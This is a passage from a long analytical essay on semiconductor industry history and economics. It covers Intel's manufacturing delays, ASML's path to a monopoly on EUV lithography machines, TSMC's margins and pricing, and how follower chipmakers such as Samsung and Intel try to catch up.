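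A better criticism of management is that Intel kept to the plan for so long. It repeatedly announced dates and missed them. In 2019 Swan was calling for "more truth and transparency" and a freer flow of information between units, which suggests that bad news had not always been shared. If managers had understood the problems better in 2015, they might have accepted slightly coarser wires and less density. That would have been a hard choice, because it meant redesigning chips already in development, but Intel had four years to make it.

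Communications of the ACM mainly blames Intel's commitment to making its own chips, an old strength that it says became a liability. In 2023 Intel spent 48% of its revenue on capital investment, about the same share as TSMC, and also had to pay for designing processors. Intel's share had been only about 21% in 2018, and it rose partly because revenue fell and partly because Intel was building factories to catch up, so the 2023 figure reflects the aftermath of falling behind more than the cause. Being a foundry did not guarantee success either, since GlobalFoundries was one and gave up on 7 nm in 2018.

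In-house manufacturing made the failure far more damaging. AMD, which no longer had its own factories, moved to 7 nm with TSMC while Intel's designers waited for a process that was not ready. Those designers also could not easily take their business away from Intel's factories. Apple split an order between TSMC and Samsung in 2015, and a foundry that missed its dates by three years would have lost such a customer long before the process worked.

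## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

Intel and TSMC have each led chipmaking, but both have to buy their EUV machines from ASML, the only company that makes them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, a different company took the lead in lithography with almost every new kind of machine, and in 1990 ASML still had less than a tenth of the market.

### Why leaders kept losing their place

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, who studied how companies handle new technology, published an account of this turnover in 1990. They collected the costs and sales of every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in and around the industry. The table shows shares of total sales of each kind of machine up to 1986.

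| Kind of machine | Leader | Share of the company that led the previous kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Contact aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask. Proximity aligners left a small gap between them. Later machines projected the pattern from a distance, and steppers projected it onto one small area of the wafer at a time.

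The companies that lost the lead had usually expected the new machine and spent heavily on their own version. Henderson and Clark think these companies failed because the parts stayed much the same but had to work together in a new way, which they call architectural innovation. Engineers tend to assume that they already understand a machine when its parts look familiar, whereas a completely new technology makes it obvious that they have a lot to learn.

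Kasper Instruments sold about half of all contact aligners in 1973, when it introduced a proximity aligner, a version that could also leave a gap between the mask and the wafer during exposure. A contact aligner separates the two only while the operator lines them up, so the accuracy of the gap hardly matters, but in a proximity aligner the sharpness of the pattern depends on it. Kasper changed the old gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained of poor accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact machines. Its engineers then examined Canon's proximity aligner, which had a much better gap mechanism, and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

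Kasper also had trouble with high-volume production and changed its top managers several times, so the gap mechanism was not its only problem. People interviewed years after a failure may remember it as simpler than it was. But GCA later made the same mistake when it described the Nikon stepper that displaced its own as a copy. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components affected one another.

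### A company that bought its parts

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese camera makers, paused the turnover in market leadership. Nikon became the largest seller of lithography machines in Japan in 1983 and in the world by 1990, and the two companies together held 70 to 75% of the market until about 1995. ASML then began to gain on them, raising its share from 14% in 1995 to 20% in 1997.

ASML started in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and ASM International, which made chipmaking equipment. Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and much of their other hardware, but ASML could not afford to, according to Winston, who writes the newsletter Frontier. It bought lenses, motors and stages from other companies and concentrated on making them work together.

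Buying parts seems to have become an advantage as the machines grew more complicated. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003) argues that doing research in-house, as Nikon and Canon did, had begun to hold back innovation. *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* (Chuma, 2005) adds that such complex machines have to be divided, at least provisionally, into modules that specialists inside and outside the company can work on, and that ASML did this better than its rivals. This is consistent with Henderson and Clark's explanation, since a company that buys its parts has to keep working out how they fit together. But Nikon and Canon also made their own parts when they dominated the industry, so in-house production can't have been a weakness from the start.

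ASML also had a faster machine. Before exposing a wafer, a lithography machine has to measure exactly where the existing patterns are and how flat the surface is. If the machine has only one stage to hold wafers, the lens is idle during these measurements. ASML's TWINSCAN machines, introduced in 2001, have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. If measuring a wafer takes 15 seconds and exposing it takes 30 (invented figures), a one-stage machine finishes 80 wafers an hour and a two-stage machine finishes 120.

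The next improvement was immersion. In the early 2000s, the industry planned to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm light. The Fab's *Lithography Wars*, an unsigned web book, recounts that Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, told a workshop in July 2002 that this plan was unrealistic. Lin proposed keeping the 193 nm light and putting water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength by a factor of 1.44, to 134 nm, shorter than the planned 157 nm, and chipmakers could keep most of the lasers and materials they already used.

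ASML was already the largest seller of lithography machines in 2001, when it bought the fourth largest, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). *The Fab* credits immersion with taking ASML past Nikon and Canon, but immersion probably widened a lead that ASML already had. Nikon also made immersion machines, so immersion did not give ASML a monopoly. Nikon's patent disputes with ASML and Zeiss over immersion lasted until January 2019, when ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon €150 million and the three companies planned to license each other's patents, according to *ASML, Carl Zeiss, and Nikon to Settle Legal Disputes Over Immersion Lithography* (Shilov, 2019).

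### From a drop of tin to the wafer

No lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator fires 50,000 droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber. A powerful laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms have lost many of their electrons. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, puts the plasma at 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface. At that temperature, tin gives off much of its light at about 13.5 nm.

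Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses curved mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with the pattern on its surface. The first mirror collects light from the plasma, others shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, and a final set shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer.

EUV mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, because a plain metal mirror facing the beam would reflect almost none of the light. Each boundary between layers reflects a little. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength, so light that reflects from one pair deeper travels one full wavelength farther, down and back. The crests of the reflected waves therefore line up, and the weak reflections add up to about 70% of the incoming light.

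A mirror that loses 30% would be no great problem if there were only one. With about 11 mirrors, including the mask, the share of light that reaches the wafer is

0.7 × 0.7 × ... (11 times) = 0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Small changes in the mirrors make a big difference to this result. With mirrors that reflect 72%, the wafer would get about a third more light, and with 65% it would get less than half as much.

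### Why the light source took so long

A weak source can print the same pattern as a strong one, but it takes longer:

time per wafer = energy the resist needs / power that reaches the wafer + time for moving the wafer

According to Hofman, a 250-watt source allowed a machine to process 125 wafers an hour, or one every 29 seconds. If moving the wafer takes 10 of those seconds and exposure takes the other 19, a 25-watt source would lengthen exposure to 190 seconds and cut output to 18 wafers an hour. A chipmaker would then need seven machines to match the output of one with a 250-watt source, and each machine cost about $120 million in 2010.

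Using less light on each wafer would have made the edges of the printed lines rougher. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same energy arrives in a fourteenth as many photons. When only a few photons land on each spot, their number varies noticeably from spot to spot, and this variation makes the edges rough.

Engineers had expected the optics to be the hardest part, but Zeiss solved that problem fairly early. ASML shipped its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, and it printed its first image on Christmas Eve. Getting the light source to 250 watts took most of the following decade. Customers compared the source with what ASML had promised. Hofman quotes Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, as saying that at a conference "they practically crucified us."

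Samsung released the first phones with chips made on EUV machines in 2019. Benschop had predicted that EUV would be in volume production in 2006, and admitted that it was 13 years late. Some of the delay came from the chipmakers, who needed one or two process generations to learn to use the machines and to develop suitable masks and resists.

### The American laboratories and their licence terms

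EUV lithography originated outside ASML. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT showed the first images to a sceptical audience in 1986. The same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government for money to develop the idea, but the government's reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. Fifteen years later, Intel was making transistors with gates shorter than that. Researchers first called EUV lithography "soft X-ray lithography" but changed the name in 1993, partly because another kind of X-ray lithography had a bad reputation.

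American government laboratories did much of the early work on EUV. When the Department of Energy stopped paying for it in the mid-1990s, Intel kept the researchers together and in 1997 led the founding of a consortium called EUV LLC. Motorola and AMD joined, followed later by Micron, Infineon and IBM. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* describes how Intel's research director, John Carruthers, proposed a billion-dollar bet on EUV. Andrew Grove, the chief executive, pounded the table but gave in after Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

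The consortium committed $250 million to the laboratories and received the rights to everything they invented for it. But the contract required members to use the inventions in ways that benefited American manufacturing, and the government would not let Japanese toolmakers license them. Nikon and Canon, then the leading lithography companies, could not join.

ASML was allowed to join EUV LLC, though some American officials objected. In 1999 it promised to build a factory in the United States as large as its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what it learned in a European research programme. A former head of EUV LLC, quoted by VerWey, later wrote that shutting out Japanese companies "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment."

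The licence terms clearly helped ASML, but they were probably not enough to make it the only maker of EUV machines. Japan had its own research programmes, which held technical exchanges with the American consortium from 2001. In 2007 Nikon announced that it was about to ship its first two EUV machines, one of them to Intel. Nikon lost time and access to American research because of the exclusion, but it could still build a machine.

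### How Nikon and Canon dropped out

In 1997 a task force set up by SEMATECH, the American research consortium, ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to conventional lithography. Canon had invested heavily in printing with X-rays through a mask held close to the wafer and did not give this up until 2001. Nikon worked on both EUV and printing with electron beams, but abandoned electron beams in 2005 because the machines would have been too slow.

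ASML was no better than Nikon at predicting the winner in the 1990s, but it changed its mind sooner. It too had backed electron beams, in a joint venture with the American toolmaker Applied Materials. It closed the venture in early 2001, four years before Nikon stopped, because it judged that electron beams were slower and that EUV would last for more generations of chips.

ASML bought SVG in the same year. SVG was the last American maker of lithography machines and had long supplied Intel, so the purchase removed a possible EUV competitor and gave ASML a better chance of winning Intel's orders. The US government approved the purchase after a long national security review, on the condition that ASML sell Tinsley, SVG's optics company.

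Intel did not want to depend on ASML alone. In 2003 it bought $90 million worth of Nikon bonds, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV. But development costs kept rising. In 2001 toolmakers quoted $15 to $20 million for an EUV machine. By 2010 ASML's pre-production machine cost $120 million and still could not process enough wafers. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

ASML itself was short of money by then. In 2012 it asked its largest customers to invest. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. The money paid for shares in ASML and five years of EUV research. Later that year, ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the Californian company developing the light source, and completed the purchase in 2013.

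In 2012, three chipmakers that competed fiercely with each other all invested in ASML. Chipmakers normally prefer to have two suppliers of a machine, because competition keeps prices down, but in this case the likely alternative to a single supplier was no EUV machine at all.

### Why the market has room for only one supplier

EUV machines cost billions to develop before anyone could sell many of them. ASML shipped its hundredth in December 2020, ten years after its first, an average of ten a year. To use invented figures, if a machine cost €6 billion to develop and each one sold for €80 million more than it cost to build, a single supplier selling ten a year would recover its development costs in seven and a half years. Two suppliers that split the market equally would each need fifteen years, and by then customers would want the next generation.

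The market is now about five times as large, which would make room for a second supplier if it could start on equal terms with ASML. But a newcomer would have to pay for its own development while ASML sold machines whose development its customers had already helped to fund. It would also have to win over chipmakers that have spent years adjusting their masks, resists and design software to ASML's machines.

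A newcomer would also have to copy much of ASML's supplier network. According to VerWey, ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself and buys the rest from some 5,000 companies. Winston notes that each of the hardest parts has only one qualified supplier. Zeiss makes all the optics, and Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers. ASML has owned Cymer since 2013 and also bought a 24.9% stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors.

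EUV was also more obviously new than the changes that brought down Kasper and GCA. An EUV machine works in a vacuum, uses mirrors, and gets its light from vaporized tin, so it was clearly not a modified version of the old machine. ASML knew it had to relearn almost everything, and it was used to learning from suppliers. This may be why the largest company survived the transition this time, though a single case is not enough to show it.

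### Sales, prices and high-NA machines

ASML had total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and expects €44 to €45 billion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Its EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, 39% more than in 2024 (Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*).

ASML does not publish a price list, but prices can be estimated from its accounts. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 44 standard EUV machines and four high-NA machines, up from 42 and two in 2024. Revenue from high-NA machines rose by €0.7 billion with two more sold, so each costs roughly €350 million. The four sold in 2025 account for about €1.4 billion of EUV revenue, which leaves €10.2 billion for the 44 standard machines, or about €230 million each. VerWey's figure of $350 million for an EUV machine is therefore too high for a standard machine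 and closer to the price of a high-NA one.

The same calculation gives about €180 million for a standard machine in 2024, so the average price rose by more than a quarter in one year. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML executives explained that most machines sold in 2025 were a new model that processes 220 wafers an hour instead of 160. Customers who switched to it paid more per machine but probably less per wafer.

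ASML can't build these machines fast enough to meet demand. It can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, according to ASML (2026). Another 30% increase in 2028 would bring the number to about 110. By October 2026, ASML expected demand to exceed even this higher capacity in both years, mainly because of investment in AI, and some customers were asking about orders for 2030.

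Chipmakers have been slower to adopt high-NA machines. In 2022 ASML expected them to be in high-volume production in 2025, but its *Annual Report 2025* gives 2027. The delay is partly due to cost. A high-NA machine costs about 1.5 times as much as a standard one and processes 175 wafers an hour instead of 220, so the machine cost per exposure is nearly twice as high. It pays for itself where one exposure replaces two or more, especially since each exposure avoided also saves a mask and several other steps.

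Intel was the first to use high-NA machines for chips it sells in volume. In July 2026 it was using them to print some layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The yields matched those of standard EUV machines, which is good evidence that high-NA machines work in a factory. Using them does not make Intel's chips denser, though. Intel can print the same layers on either kind of machine, so their features can't be finer than a standard machine can print.

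Memory makers are also preparing to use high-NA. By October 2025, the Korean memory company SK Hynix had received its first machine, and customers had run more than 300,000 wafers in total on high-NA machines, according to Moomoo's *ASML Holding Q3 2025 earnings conference call*.

### Fourteen years late, with little effect on density

In the mid-1990s the industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005 to keep Moore's law going. EUV did not arrive until 2019, but the density trend shows no long flat stretch between those dates.

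From Intel's best process of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018, transistor density rose 27-fold without EUV, doubling every 2.3 years instead of every two. Chipmakers used immersion lithography and multi-patterning instead. Engineers had underestimated optical lithography before, and Henderson described its "unexpectedly long old age" in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994).

The delay raised costs instead. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with conventional machines but only nine with EUV. ASML has an interest in making EUV look good, but TSMC and Samsung both switched as soon as the machines were productive enough, which supports the comparison.

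EUV's late arrival also affected which company led. If EUV had been ready by 2015, Intel could have avoided quadruple patterning on the finest wires of its 10 nm process, though the other new techniques might still have delayed the process. The industry's best density kept rising while another company took the lead.

EUV's arrival is just as hard to see in the trend. The trend has slowed further since 2020, even though TSMC has used EUV heavily since its 5 nm process.

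### The same machine for every chipmaker

ASML's monopoly tends to keep the leading chipmakers closer together technically, because ASML sells to all of them. If Intel had developed EUV machines on its own and kept them for itself, its competitors would have had to do without or spend decades developing their own.

Intel paid more for EUV than any other chipmaker. It led the American consortium and contributed two thirds of the $6 billion that customers committed in 2012. Its money helped create machines that its rivals could also buy, and Samsung and TSMC used them in volume production in 2019, four years before Intel did.

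ASML has good reason to sell to every chipmaker, since it would have little power to set its prices if it had only one customer left. A chipmaker that wanted to be the only buyer of EUV machines would have to compensate ASML for all the other sales it gave up while the arrangement lasted. However, the Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines to Chinese chipmakers.

The first buyer gets some advantage. Intel finished installing the first commercial high-NA machine in 2024, but Samsung and TSMC each had one by July 2025. That head start of about a year is short compared with the four years by which Intel trailed its rivals in using standard EUV.

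While ASML can't meet demand, chipmakers that ordered early can expand their factories in 2027 and 2028, but others may have to wait, however good their processes are. The shortage affects how many chips a company can make more than how dense they are, since a few machines are enough to develop a new process.

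## What a technical lead brought its holder

Intel's sales kept growing for years after TSMC overtook it in transistor density. ASML has no competitor in EUV, yet its profit margin is lower than that of TSMC, which has competitors. A technical lead was worth most when customers could not easily buy elsewhere, which depended only partly on the size of the lead.

### Intel's sales kept rising

| Year | TSMC's density ÷ Intel's at year end | Intel's revenue |
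|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.8 | $55.9 billion |
| 2017 | 1.4 | $62.8 billion |
| 2018 | 2.4 | $70.8 billion |
| 2022 | 2.0 | $63 billion |
| 2023 | 1.8 | $54 billion |

In 2018 Intel postponed its 10 nm chips again, and TSMC opened the widest density gap in the table. Intel's revenue still rose 13% from 2017, and its operating income rose 29%. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, slipped only from 62.3% to 61.7%. Sales of PC chips rose 9% to $37.0 billion, so the rest of the company, mostly data-centre business, must have grown by about 17%.

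Revenue was still growing in the second quarter of 2020, when it rose 20% to $19.7 billion, a rate of almost $79 billion a year. The pandemic probably helped, since many people needed computers to work from home.

Intel's fall came in 2022, five years after TSMC passed it in density. By 2024, revenue was down to $53.1 billion, a quarter less than in 2018, and Intel (2025) reported a loss of $4.38 per share, compared with a profit of $4.48 in 2018. Most of the 2024 loss came from items that Intel leaves out of its adjusted results, but the adjusted figure also fell, from a profit of $4.58 per share to a loss of $0.13.

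Intel's sales also fell for reasons other than manufacturing. Communications of the ACM points out that the PC market had matured and that data centres were running more and more AI software on Nvidia's graphics chips. Intel's share of data-centre processors fell from as much as 90% to a little over 75% of new shipments in 2024. AMD and makers of chips based on ARM, the processor architecture used in phones, gained the share Intel lost. In a market of constant size and prices, a drop from 90% to 75% costs a company a sixth of its sales. Intel's sales outside PCs totalled $33.8 billion in 2018, so by this rough measure the lost server share explains at most $6 billion of the $18 billion fall. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as PCs, lower prices or weaker demand.

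### Why customers stayed

Many customers stayed with Intel because of their software. By the mid-1990s, about five million applications ran on PCs with Intel's processors and Microsoft's Windows, and a company that switched to a different kind of processor risked losing the use of its programs. Apple could switch more easily because it controlled both its computers and their operating system. In June 2020 it announced that it would replace the Intel processors in its computers with its own ARM-based chips, which TSMC makes. Apple said its chips performed better than Intel's, and the ARM design also used less battery power, so Intel's manufacturing was not the only reason for the switch.

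AMD's processors run the same programs as Intel's, so software did not protect Intel from AMD. AMD's difficulty was getting enough chips made. Intel's gross margin implies that producing half of what it sold in 2018 cost about $13.6 billion. TSMC (2018) reported revenue of $8.49 billion for the third quarter, or about $34 billion a year, from all its customers. To replace half of Intel's output, AMD would have needed at least 40% of TSMC's business. TSMC had then been making 7 nm chips in volume for only a few months, and Apple wanted them too.

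Large buyers also commit well in advance. A computer maker designs a model around a particular processor, and a data-centre operator tests a new processor at length before ordering thousands. Some of Intel's sales in 2018 therefore probably resulted from choices customers had made when its 14 nm process was still competitive.

Even now, Intel's sales depend heavily on how much its competitors can supply, because buyers will take the second-best chips when chips are scarce. In its annual report for 2025, Intel told shareholders that supply constraints had kept it from fully meeting "very strong market demand". *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were 25% higher than a year earlier, although it was still losing money. TSMC's best process was still about 1.3 times as dense as Intel's.

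### Investors reacted sooner

When Intel announced the 7 nm delay on 23 July 2020, its shares fell 10% in after-hours trading, even though it reported the 20% rise in revenue the same day. AMD's shares rose 7%. As Pressman noted, they had already gained 30% that year, compared with 1% for Intel's, so investors had favored AMD before the news.

Over the following weeks, Intel lost about $50 billion in market value, according to Bruck's article in the South China Morning Post, and most investment-bank analysts who covered the industry told clients to sell. Bruck adds that TSMC's value rose by more than 50% "over the same period", but the gain is so large that some of it probably came before the announcement.

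A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall long before sales do. In December 2024 the stock market valued AMD at $222 billion and Intel at $104 billion, although Intel's revenue in 2023 was more than twice AMD's. TSMC was worth $958 billion. These differences don't measure the value of better manufacturing alone, because hopes for AI account for part of them.

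### TSMC's margin rose while its density lead shrank

In the third quarter of 2018, when its density lead over Intel was close to its widest, TSMC had a gross margin of 47.4%, well below Intel's. The two margins are not quite comparable, because Intel also had to pay for processor design out of its margin. But TSMC's margin then rose while Intel closed much of the density gap. TSMC (2025) reported a margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was 66.4%, on revenue of $46.7 billion, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

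The main change was in demand. AI companies want more advanced chips than the industry can make, and customers have few alternatives to TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75%, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024. Samsung's share fell from 10% to 6% over the same period. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) estimates TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 73% for that quarter.

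TSMC's share of the most advanced work is even higher. TSMC (2026) reported that 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter came from 7 nm and newer processes. That percentage of its $40.2 billion total revenue is about $31 billion, a slight overestimate because not all revenue comes from wafers. Samsung's foundry business had revenue of $3.26 billion. Even if all of that came from advanced processes, TSMC would have about 90% of the two companies' combined revenue from them. The calculation leaves out the chips that Intel makes for itself.

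TSMC earned this much without being first to market with 2 nm-class chips. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC still gained market share because its older processes were fully booked.

TSMC's newest process lowers the company's margin at first, because a new process starts with expensive equipment and lower yields. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the 2 nm process grew from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue, and gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to the growing shipments of 2 nm chips. The 3 nm generation and the 5 nm generation, which dates from 2020, brought in 61% of wafer revenue, so much of the reward for a technical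 lead comes years after the company gains it.

### Rising prices

TSMC is now raising its prices. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes a reported plan to charge 5 to 10% more for advanced processes in 2027. Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered would pay another 10 to 15%. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of price increases and that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance.

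If production costs stayed the same, a 10% price increase across all of TSMC's business would raise its gross margin from 66.4% to 69.5%. But costs are rising too. *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) links the price increases to more expensive materials and equipment and to the new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany. TSMC would not discuss the reported figures but said it bases prices on long-term value to customers, not short-term market conditions.

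There is some evidence that TSMC has charged less than it could. S&P Global (2026) found that TSMC beat profit forecasts in the second quarter mainly by selling more wafers, while the average price per wafer was lower than expected. A company with full factories could have charged more. TSMC also has a competitive reason to hold prices down, since raising them makes Intel's and Samsung's factories more attractive. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) reports that the increases have already prompted discussion of whether Intel could raise its own prices.

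### Why ASML charges less than it could

ASML's gross margin rose from 51.6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ASML (2025), to 57.5% a year later, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. The later figure is already within the range of 56 to 60% that the company had projected for 2030, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. It may be a little higher than usual, since trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive as saying that upgrades to machines already in use had sold surprisingly well.

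ASML's margin is no higher than TSMC's. One reason is that ASML has a monopoly only in EUV, and its margin also covers older kinds of machine that Nikon and Canon sell too. Another is that it buys about 85% of each EUV machine from other companies, whose profits are part of its costs.

Even so, ASML could charge more. It has a waiting list, so it could raise its prices until the list disappeared and still sell every machine it makes. Its customers could afford the increase. Doubling the price of every EUV machine ASML sold in 2025 would have cost them an extra €11.6 billion in total, and TSMC alone earned a gross profit of about $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

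The most likely explanation is that ASML wants the same few companies to keep buying for decades. They helped pay for EUV in 2012, and ASML might need them to share the cost of another machine. If ASML charged them most of what EUV saved them, they would have less reason to help again and more reason to pay someone else to develop an alternative. They could also keep old machines longer, or put off buying high-NA machines, as several have done.

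Its recent prices fit this explanation. The model behind the 2025 price rise is so much faster that the price per wafer of hourly capacity fell by about 7%, which gives customers a reason to use EUV on more layers.

### Customers, suppliers and governments

TSMC has most of the bargaining power while its factories are full, but it could quickly lose some of it. It plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and in the second quarter it spent $15.7 billion, or 39% of that quarter's revenue (TSMC, 2026). Most of a factory's costs continue whether or not it has orders. For example, if TSMC had revenue of 100 and production costs of 34, of which 25 were fixed (an invented split), a 30% drop in orders would cut revenue to 70 but costs only to about 31. Its gross margin would fall from 66% to 55%. Asking customers to pay in advance shifts some of this risk to them.

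The danger is greater when a few buyers make up much of the demand. Apple and Nvidia are so large that Samsung or Intel would find it worthwhile to adapt a process for them, and Apple has split an order between two foundries before. ASML has even fewer potential buyers for its most advanced machines. During a shortage, another chipmaker would take a cancelled machine, but in 2012 ASML had to ask its customers for money.

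TSMC can build a factory, but it can't fill it with EUV machines faster than ASML delivers them, and ASML can't build the machines faster than Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML is Zeiss's only customer for EUV mirrors. Each of these companies could stop the others, but would lose its own sales by doing so.

Governments also limit leaders by deciding which countries ASML may sell EUV machines to and by supporting companies that have fallen behind. In March 2024 the US government promised Intel $8.5 billion in grants and $11 billion in loans, partly because it did not want to depend on factories in Taiwan. The grants alone equalled about a third of Intel's capital spending in 2023. A government that considers chip factories essential may keep a weaker competitor in business long after customers would have abandoned it.

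### Did the leaders shut others out?

Intel kept its best processes to itself. This protected its processors but left other chip designers' orders to the foundries, and those orders later helped pay for TSMC's advance.

Excluding AMD was harder, because customers wanted a second supplier. In 1982 IBM insisted that AMD also make the processors for its PC, and AMD went on designing compatible chips. Intel tried to restrict AMD's sales. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates if they bought nearly all their processors from it, and for paying some of them to delay or cancel products with AMD's chips. European courts later rejected the Commission's case on the rebates but upheld its finding on the payments. Intel also paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle their disputes. Intel had the best transistors when it did this, but the rebates worked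 because computer makers needed Intel's processors and AMD could not have supplied them all.

Intel could also have used the profits from its technical lead to buy companies in new markets. In 2005 its chief executive, Paul Otellini, suggested buying Nvidia for $20 billion. The board could not know how important Nvidia would be twenty years later, and it refused because of the price and because Intel had not absorbed earlier acquisitions well.

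ASML could have stopped any chipmaker from using EUV by refusing to sell it machines, but ASML does not make chips, so it would have lost a customer and gained little.

TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own design, so it gains no market by refusing a customer. It makes processors for AMD and is willing to make them for Intel. But in a shortage it has to choose which orders to fill first, and advance payments and premiums for extra capacity favour the richest customers. Even if TSMC doesn't turn a small chip designer away, the designer may have to wait or redesign its chip for Samsung or Intel.

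## How followers catch up, and how long it takes

A company that matches the leader's current process is still behind by the time it has done so, because the leader keeps improving. How long it takes to draw level depends on the difference in pace:

time to catch up = lag in years / (follower's pace − leader's pace)

A company that is 2.5 years behind and improves one and a half times as fast as the leader gains half a year on the leader each year, so it catches up in five years. If it improves only one and a quarter times as fast, it needs ten. If the leader stalls, a follower moving at the leader's usual pace needs just 2.5 years. TSMC overtook Intel mainly because Intel stalled. TSMC has not stalled, so Samsung and Intel have had to try to improve faster than it does.

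### Samsung had the machines first

Samsung has usually had new lithography machines as early as TSMC, and it announced production with EUV in October 2018, some months before TSMC. On 30 June 2022 it also became the first company to start production with a new kind of transistor, gate-all-around, in its 3 nm process. TSMC kept using fin transistors in its 3 nm process and changed to gate-all-around only with N2 in late 2025.

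In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets of silicon, and the gate covers all four sides of each sheet, compared with only three sides of a fin. To make the sheets, the factory lays down alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into a narrow stack. It then dissolves the silicon-germanium, leaving gaps of roughly 10 nm between the silicon sheets, and fills the gaps with insulator and metal. If some silicon-germanium remains, or the metal fills one gap less well than another, the transistor leaks current or switches at the wrong voltage.

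Toolmakers sell machines that can do each of these steps, but the chipmaker has to work out the settings. A longer etch removes more of the silicon-germanium but also thins the sheets, and thinner sheets need different settings in later steps. Because hundreds of steps affect one another, engineers can find a good combination of settings only by running wafers and tracing the faults. A competitor that buys the same etching machine doesn't get what those engineers have recorded and learned.

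Samsung's first 3 nm chips reportedly went to a maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment, whose small chips suit a new process. Korean press reports in 2024 put the yield of the process's second version at only about 20%. Samsung had hoped to use its own processor in the Galaxy S25 phones of early 2025 but used Qualcomm chips made by TSMC. Google moved its phone processors from Samsung to TSMC the same year.

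Samsung's 2 nm process had a better yield, 50 to 60%, in July 2026, but TechInsights thought the process looked more like an evolution of the 3 nm one than a new step. The earlier figure comes from unnamed sources and is for a different chip, so comparing the two yields doesn't give an exact rate of improvement. Still, Samsung had been making gate-all-around transistors for four years, and TSMC was already producing its first ones in high volume. Samsung seems to have learned less from its early start than TSMC did from its much larger production of older chips.

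Samsung may win back customers before it catches up technically. Customers now wait more than a year for TSMC's 2 nm process, according to TechInsights, and Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025.

### Intel's five processes in four years

Intel tried to move faster than TSMC. In July 2021 Pat Gelsinger promised five processes in four years and a return to the lead by 2025. The first, Intel 7, was Intel's existing 10 nm process under a new name. Intel 4 followed in 2023 and Intel 3 in 2024. Intel dropped the fourth, 20A, in September 2024 to concentrate on the fifth, 18A, according to The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025). Volume production of 18A began in the last quarter of 2025. Intel had therefore brought out three new processes in a little over four years, compared with one in the seven years before the plan.

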